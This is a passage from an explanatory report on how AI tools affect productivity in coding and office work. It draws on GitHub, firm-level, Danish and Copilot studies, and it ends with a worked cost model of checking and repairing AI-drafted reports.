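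The increase in output associated with AI use shrinks as code gets closer to becoming a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted AI with a similar programmer from a year earlier. Using the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, was associated with about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (sets of saved changes). It was associated with only 1.5 times as many projects worked on and 1.3 times as many releases.

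Demirer and colleagues attribute this to later stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, where A is the amount of code and H the human effort,

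output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Raising A to 2.8 without more human effort raises output to only 1.24, and even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it above 1.26.

Releasing more apps doesn't necessarily lead to more use either. Three of the four app marketplaces in the study gained noticeably more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of them. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study leaves out software companies build for their own use.

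*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines records from 718 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of completed work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review seems to have been the bottleneck. The French site Developpez.com reported on the study in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, saying that review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled.

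*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 programmers on public projects and found the opposite: reviews became faster and less detailed after the programmers started working with agents. The same happened in projects without agents, so AI may not have been the cause. A company that depends on its code may also review it more carefully than volunteers do.

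Even a large gain in coding can have a modest effect on a whole project. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), which surveyed users of Claude Code, puts code-related tasks at 30% to 40% of project time. If those tasks take 35% of the time and AI halves the time they take, the whole project takes 17.5% less time.

The research is also hard to combine because studies use different measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A single study typically used five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one answer for every setting.

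### Trials and records of office work

In experiments, mainly on writing and analysis, office workers have worked faster and produced better work with AI. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 models. Experts graded the results from 0 to 7, and AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91.

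Participants earned a fixed fee for each acceptable task, so their basic pay per minute measures speed. It rose by 81% with AI. The increase was 83 cents a minute on writing and analysis, but only 18 cents on tasks that needed other tools, such as making a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The smaller gain could be due to chance. It is also weak evidence about current agents, because participants had to use a text chatbot with limited access to tools.

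Microsoft's trial of its 365 Copilot assistant, run at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, measured ordinary work instead of set tasks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used it in more than half the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. They also finished documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. An earlier analysis, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found no sign that people saved time by neglecting their email, since they replied to as many conversations as their colleagues.

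Savings like these had not affected pay or hours in Denmark by the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked official records to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accounting, law, teaching and software development. Chatbot users' earnings and recorded hours changed no differently from those of similar workers, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Chatbots may still have saved time, since 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

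The average saving was small, though, at 3% of working time, or about an hour a week (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder notes that this figure relies on workers' own estimates, which METR's trial suggests could be too high. Chatbots also created new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, for about 8% of users, rising to 17% where employers promoted AI.

These studies all tested older chatbots and assistants, so they are better evidence about getting help with an email or a report than about giving a current agent a whole project.

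### Is heavy use in coding a sign of greater skill?

Programmers were among the first to adopt AI, but many other people use it too. In the Danish occupations, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where their employer did nothing to promote it, and 7% used one every day. Chatbots should be especially useful in these occupations, so the figures don't describe the whole workforce.

AI companies also publish records of what people ask their models to do, but each company's records cover only its own products, so one that sells a popular coding tool will see a lot of coding. Humlum and Vestergaard's survey avoids this problem because it covers all chatbots and includes people who don't use any.

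Coding with AI also leaves more public traces than office work does. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub. Researchers can count these commits because the tool adds its name by default, but budgets and board presentations made with AI seldom carry such a label.

Measures of usage also depend on the unit counted. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report that Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that one person used 281 billion of them, almost half a percent of the total. An agent that works on code for hours can likewise use more tokens than thousands of short questions about office work.

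Even a perfect record of how people use a model would be weak evidence of how good it is at each task. Programmers can check code by running it, and a coding agent can start work as soon as it has the code base, but an office agent may need permission to open emails, contracts and customer records. A company could therefore use AI mostly for coding even if the model were equally good at coding and office work.

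Colleagues' habits and employers' encouragement also have large effects on whether people use AI. At Microsoft, engineers were far more likely to try Copilot CLI when many colleagues in their part of the company already used it. In Denmark, chatbot take-up was almost twice as high at employers that promoted the tools as at those that didn't. The employers had access to much the same models, so the gap is due more to differences between workplaces than to what AI can do.

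### Why aren't AI companies' own apps better?

AI companies can use their best models, including unreleased ones, as much as they like. If those models were good at designing products, one might expect the companies' own apps to be excellent. The podcaster Ben Davis made this argument about OpenAI's desktop app for ChatGPT and Codex, which has two sidebars on the left and a confusing collection of menus. Viticci discusses his argument in *Why Aren’t AI Labs’ Apps Better?*

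Davis thinks models now write code better than almost anyone, but he complains about choices that no program can check, such as how a dashboard is laid out or how features fit together. Viticci has had the same experience building apps with coding agents and still spends a lot of time on usability.

But people at OpenAI decide what goes into the app. Viticci suggests that AI companies may be in such a hurry to build everything that they neglect good design. When code is easy to produce, adding a feature takes less effort than deciding to leave it out. Software companies also made cluttered apps long before they had AI. The app therefore doesn't show whether a model would have designed it badly or whether nobody asked one to simplify it. A fairer test would have a model redesign the app and let users try both versions.

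### Are developers gaining less from the newest models?

The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reports that interest in the most advanced models is fading. In December, Hale's *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (2026) covered a survey in which many developers preferred unlimited access to AI over a 10% pay rise. These can both be true, since a developer may depend on AI and still find an older model good enough for most jobs, especially if the newest one costs much more.

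Other evidence is consistent with progress still being useful. Respondents to METR's survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. Epoch AI estimated the hours of human effort in each day's contributions by 41 people working on Codex. The share of days with at least 12 hours rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. There was no comparison group without AI, so better models may not be the only reason for the increase.

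In Merali's experiment, each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. Newer models also produced better work on their own, but people using them did not. Merali suggests that people stop once the result is good enough, so a better model may save them time without improving their work, and might therefore seem disappointing.

### When does work that is two-thirds right save time?

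Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand, and a model gets two reports in three completely right. The average time with AI is

time = request + checking + (1 − p) × repair

where p is the chance that the report is right and "repair" is the time needed to fix a bad one. The table assumes that writing the request takes 5 minutes.

| Kind of report | Checking | Repair if wrong | Average time with AI |
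|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are obvious and easy to fix | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Faults are obvious, but the work must start again | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Faults are hard to find, and the work must start again | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |

The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but it saves 45 minutes in the first and wastes 5 minutes in the last. If a bad report always has to be redone from scratch, AI saves time only when requesting and checking the report take less than p times the original hour in total, or 40 minutes in this example.

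Explaining tasks to a model and checking its work takes time, which may help explain METR's 2025 result. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the programmers' tasks were so unfamiliar to the models that this took more time than AI saved. Good automatic tests make code quicker to check. A basic chart is also quick to check, which may be one reason Epoch could partly automate its chart-making. A financial model, however, can take almost as long to check as to build.

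"Two-thirds right" can also mean that a third of every report is wrong, so every report needs repair. If checking takes 10 minutes and replacing the bad third takes 20, the total is 35 minutes, which still saves time. But if an early mistake affects the figures and conclusions throughout, the repair might take 50 minutes, for a total of 65.

Checks can miss faults, which other people may then have to deal with. The model described earlier gets two reports in three completely right. If each bad report that gets through takes up five hours of a colleague's time, a worker who sends every report on unchecked spends 5 minutes on each, but colleagues lose an average of 100 minutes. If a 10-minute check catches 80% of the bad reports and each takes an hour to redo, the worker spends an average of 31 minutes per report and colleagues lose 20. Checking saves 54 minutes overall, but the worker has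 a reason to skip it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) analyses this incentive and finds that a more capable model won't necessarily improve the quality of work, because people may respond by checking less.
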